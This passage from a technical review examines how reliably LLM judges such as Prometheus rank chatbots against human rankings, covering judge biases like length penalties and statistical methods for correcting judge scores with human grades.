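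(The last two rows come from an earlier set of runs.)

More than a fifth of the outcomes changed on a plain rerun, but the average barely moved because the changes largely cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcomes changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. With Gemini, well over a third of the outcomes changed, again with almost no effect on the average. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests of search engines, where agreement on system rankings can hide disagreement on individual labels.

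In the verdict-only setup, by contrast, the changes did not cancel out. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini's average fell from 53.45 to 49.36, reducing its modest lead to a near tie. This setup also dropped other instructions, including one for the judge to write its own answer first, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

A one-point shift hardly matters when comparing two models of clearly different quality, but it can matter on a leaderboard where many models have similar scores. Yorke scored three unchanged runs by Arena-Hard's own method and ranked GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models. It came 11th, 7th and 11th, because several models ranked near it scored within about two points of it.

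### Rankings by judges and by people

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested how well judges rank whole systems. They had 48 judges score responses from 63 systems to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Ten general models, each prompted in four ways, made up 40 of the judges, and the other eight were reward models. They then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one based on human votes in Chatbot Arena.

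The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall coefficient of 0.83, so it ordered about one pair of systems in twelve differently from people. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 0.82. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers list only the best combination of prompt and averaging method for each model. But people voted on responses to different prompts from those used for the judges, which may have lowered the agreement.

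Direct scoring worked better than comparison with a fixed opponent for every general model except GPT-4o. The two formats that worked best were a score from 0 to 100 and a choice of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". The five-label result is mildly encouraging for Prometheus, which also scores on five levels, although its rubrics are much more detailed.

Gera and colleagues also found two traits that help explain which judges rank well. The first is exaggerating the differences between systems. Where people preferred one system in about 80% of comparisons, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it in more than 90%. Exaggeration does not change which system wins, and it makes the winner easier to identify from a few items. The second trait is uneven treatment, measured by how much a judge's bias varies from one system to another. Ranking quality correlated with exaggeration at 0.55 and with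 uneven treatment at −0.56. Most judges were too generous to Athene-70B, and they often ranked it first. An older version of GPT-4 was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges.

Newer judges are not always better at this. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five prompted judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems, so the judges and people saw the same responses. The last column below shows how well the judges reproduced the winner people chose, using up to 100 verdicts per pair of systems.

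| Prompted judge | Agreement on single verdicts (kappa) | Agreement on the ranking (Kendall) | Pairs of systems in a different order (of 36) | Pairs where the judge did not reliably reach the human result (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
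| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |

Averaging many verdicts let the first two judges get nearly the whole ranking right, even though they agreed only weakly with individual votes, each of which came from a single user. On 22 of the 23 pairs, 25 verdicts were enough. More verdicts from the other judges would probably not have helped much, because their errors favoured particular systems. People ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth. That all three models come from Anthropic doesn't fully explain this, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems even more.

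The two larger Claude models may have favored accurate answers where users favored well-presented ones, so their lower agreement with users' votes doesn't prove worse judgment. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

Han and Kim also tested the common safeguard of trusting a conclusion only if judges from two companies agree on it. It made no difference for Haiku and Flash-Lite, because they shared their one wrong conclusion. Adding a second judge removed most of Luna's errors but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs.

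Agreement can be much lower on tasks that depend more on taste. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, reports that the Spearman correlation between judges' rankings and those of human panels was typically no higher than 0.35. Changing the judge often reordered the models.

None of these studies includes Prometheus, and no published test seems to compare its ranking of many models with a human ranking. Kim and colleagues report its correlation with human grades only for individual responses. This is partly because the available human grades cover few models per prompt. FLASK has responses from only four chatbots, and the human-graded part of BiGGen Bench has responses from four models to each prompt. Random guessing would put four models in the right order one time in 24, so even a perfect ranking would be weak evidence.

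### Stable rankings that are wrong

A judge with a consistent preference can produce the same wrong ranking every time. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) gives an example of stable rankings that differ from people's. It ranks models by having a judge compare either every pair of models or each model with one fixed opponent. The second method needs far fewer comparisons and gave nearly the same ranking, with an average Kendall coefficient of 0.90 across the choices of opponent. But the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's human ranking at only 0.48. Chatbot Arena's users ask their own questions, so some of that difference may come from the prompts.

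Length is an obvious source of such errors. Maia Polo and colleagues found that their six judges scored long responses lower than people did. For the larger Prometheus 2 on BiGGen Bench, they estimated a coefficient of −0.74 in log-odds for an increase of one standard deviation in length. A response that much longer than average thus has $e^{-0.74} = 0.48$ times the odds of scoring above any given level, compared with an average-length response that people like equally. A chatbot that writes long answers would therefore tend to rank lower with Prometheus 2 than with people, and regrading the answers would not correct this.

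A judge that treats every model alike can still rank them wrongly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that treating models alike is enough to identify the correct ranking if there are only two score levels, but not if there are three or more. With two levels, such as pass and fail, a model that deserves more passes gets more, provided the judge passes good responses more often than bad ones. With three or more, the judge may stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, which can change the ranking.

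Suppose an evaluator model gives an average of 1 to responses that deserve a 1, 2 to those that deserve a 3, and 5 to those that deserve a 5. Model A always writes responses that deserve a 3. Model B writes 60% that deserve a 1 and 40% that deserve a 5. The correct averages are 3.0 for A and 2.6 for B, so A should rank first. The evaluator gives A an average of 2.0 and B an average of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5 = 2.6$, so B ranks first instead. The evaluator scores both models the same way, but it scores middling responses too low, and all of A's responses are middling.

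Training a model on a judge's preferences also risks making that judge's ranking of the model unreliable. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives the example of a search method whose own top 20 results define which documents are relevant, so it gets a perfect score whatever its quality. Similarly, a developer who trains a chatbot on Prometheus's scores should not rely on Prometheus to rank it against others. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by training with Prometheus and testing with GPT-4o.

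### Correcting the averages with human grades

A sample of human grades can reveal these biases and correct the averages. The evaluator scores all $N$ of a model's responses, and people grade a random sample $S$ of $n$ of them. If $x_{ij}$ is the evaluator's score for model $i$ on item $j$ and $h_{ij}$ is the human score, the corrected average adds the mean difference between the two:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{ij} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S}(h_{ij} - x_{ij})$$

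Here is an invented example with 1,000 responses from each model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's average, all 1,000 responses | 3.60 | 3.50 |
| Evaluator's average, 100 sampled responses | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Human average, same 100 responses | 3.42 | 3.58 |
| Correction | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Corrected average | 3.40 | 3.60 |

Correcting the scores reverses the order of the two models. Each model needs its own correction, because a shared one would only remove the evaluator's general leniency and leave the ranking unchanged. The sample of responses that people grade also has to be random, because a correction based only on suspicious-looking responses would not apply to the rest.

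The corrected average has its own error. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_x^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's scores and $\sigma_d$ that of the human-minus-evaluator differences. With $\sigma_x = 1$ and $\sigma_d = 0.8$, it is 0.086 for each model and about 0.12 for the gap. Model B's corrected lead of 0.20 therefore has a margin of error of about 0.24, too large to establish that B is better. The sample does establish that the evaluator favours A relative to people, since the two corrections differ by 0.30 with a margin of about 0.22.

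Without the evaluator, the 100 human grades per model would give the gap a standard error of 0.14 if they also had a standard deviation of 1, so the evaluator's 2,000 scores improve the precision only modestly. If the evaluator's and people's scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$, the variance of their differences is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. This is smaller than $\sigma^2$, the variance of the human scores, only if $r$ is above 0.5. Prometheus 2's correlations with people on FLASK, 0.545 and 0.555, are just above 0.5. The first Prometheus's correlation is 0.449, so adding its scores in this way would make the estimate less precise than using the human grades alone. The relevant correlation is the one within a single model's responses, which tends to be lower than the correlation for all models together.

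Multiplying the evaluator's scores by a weight below 1 in both parts of the formula solves this problem. With the best weight, $n$ human grades combined with the evaluator's scores are worth up to $n/(1-r^2)$ human grades alone. At a correlation of $r = 0.55$, 100 human grades would be worth at most 143, which would save up to about 30% of the human grading. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that correction can save no more than half of the human labels when the evaluator is no more accurate than the models it grades.

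Bridge, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues used to find the length effect, can also correct individual scores. It first estimates how likely the judge is to give a response each possible score. For open models such as Prometheus 2, this means grading the response 50 times. It then places the response on a continuous scale and uses human grades to learn how that scale relates to human scores:

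$$Z^{judge} = \beta Z^{human} + \gamma^\top X$$

The two $Z$ terms are the response's positions on the judge's scale and the human scale, $X$ contains features such as length, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the parameters to estimate.

With 20 to 320 human-graded examples, Bridge predicted human scores more accurately than the judges' raw probabilities did, on average over the six judges. The gain was clearest on BiGGen Bench. The researchers ran this test without features such as response length, because their effects are hard to estimate from small samples. This simpler version can correct a judge that scores middling responses too low, but it can't correct a bias against long ones. The full version can adjust for length if the developer includes it as a feature and has enough human grades. The researchers measured accuracy on individual responses, so it remains unclear how much either version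 would improve a ranking of models.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses human grades to decide which judges to trust. Its system, Jury-on-Demand, has a pool of ten prompted judges. For each judge, it trains a small model to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the human one, based on features of the text such as length, vocabulary and topic. For a new response, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by that reliability.

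Jury-on-Demand's scores for whether answers were supported by retrieved documents had a Kendall correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges and 0.63 for the best single judge. A fixed weighted average fitted to the same human grades reached 0.65, so much of the gain doesn't require choosing judges separately for each response. Jury-on-Demand needs far more human grades than Bridge, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subject areas.

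These correlations are again for individual responses, and a changing jury could distort a ranking of models. If two models answer the same question in different styles, their answers may go to different judges, and the model with the stricter jury would be at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues tried to remove such differences by calibrating the judges' scores against human grades. This sometimes brought the scores closer to the human grades, but in other cases it made the bias worse.
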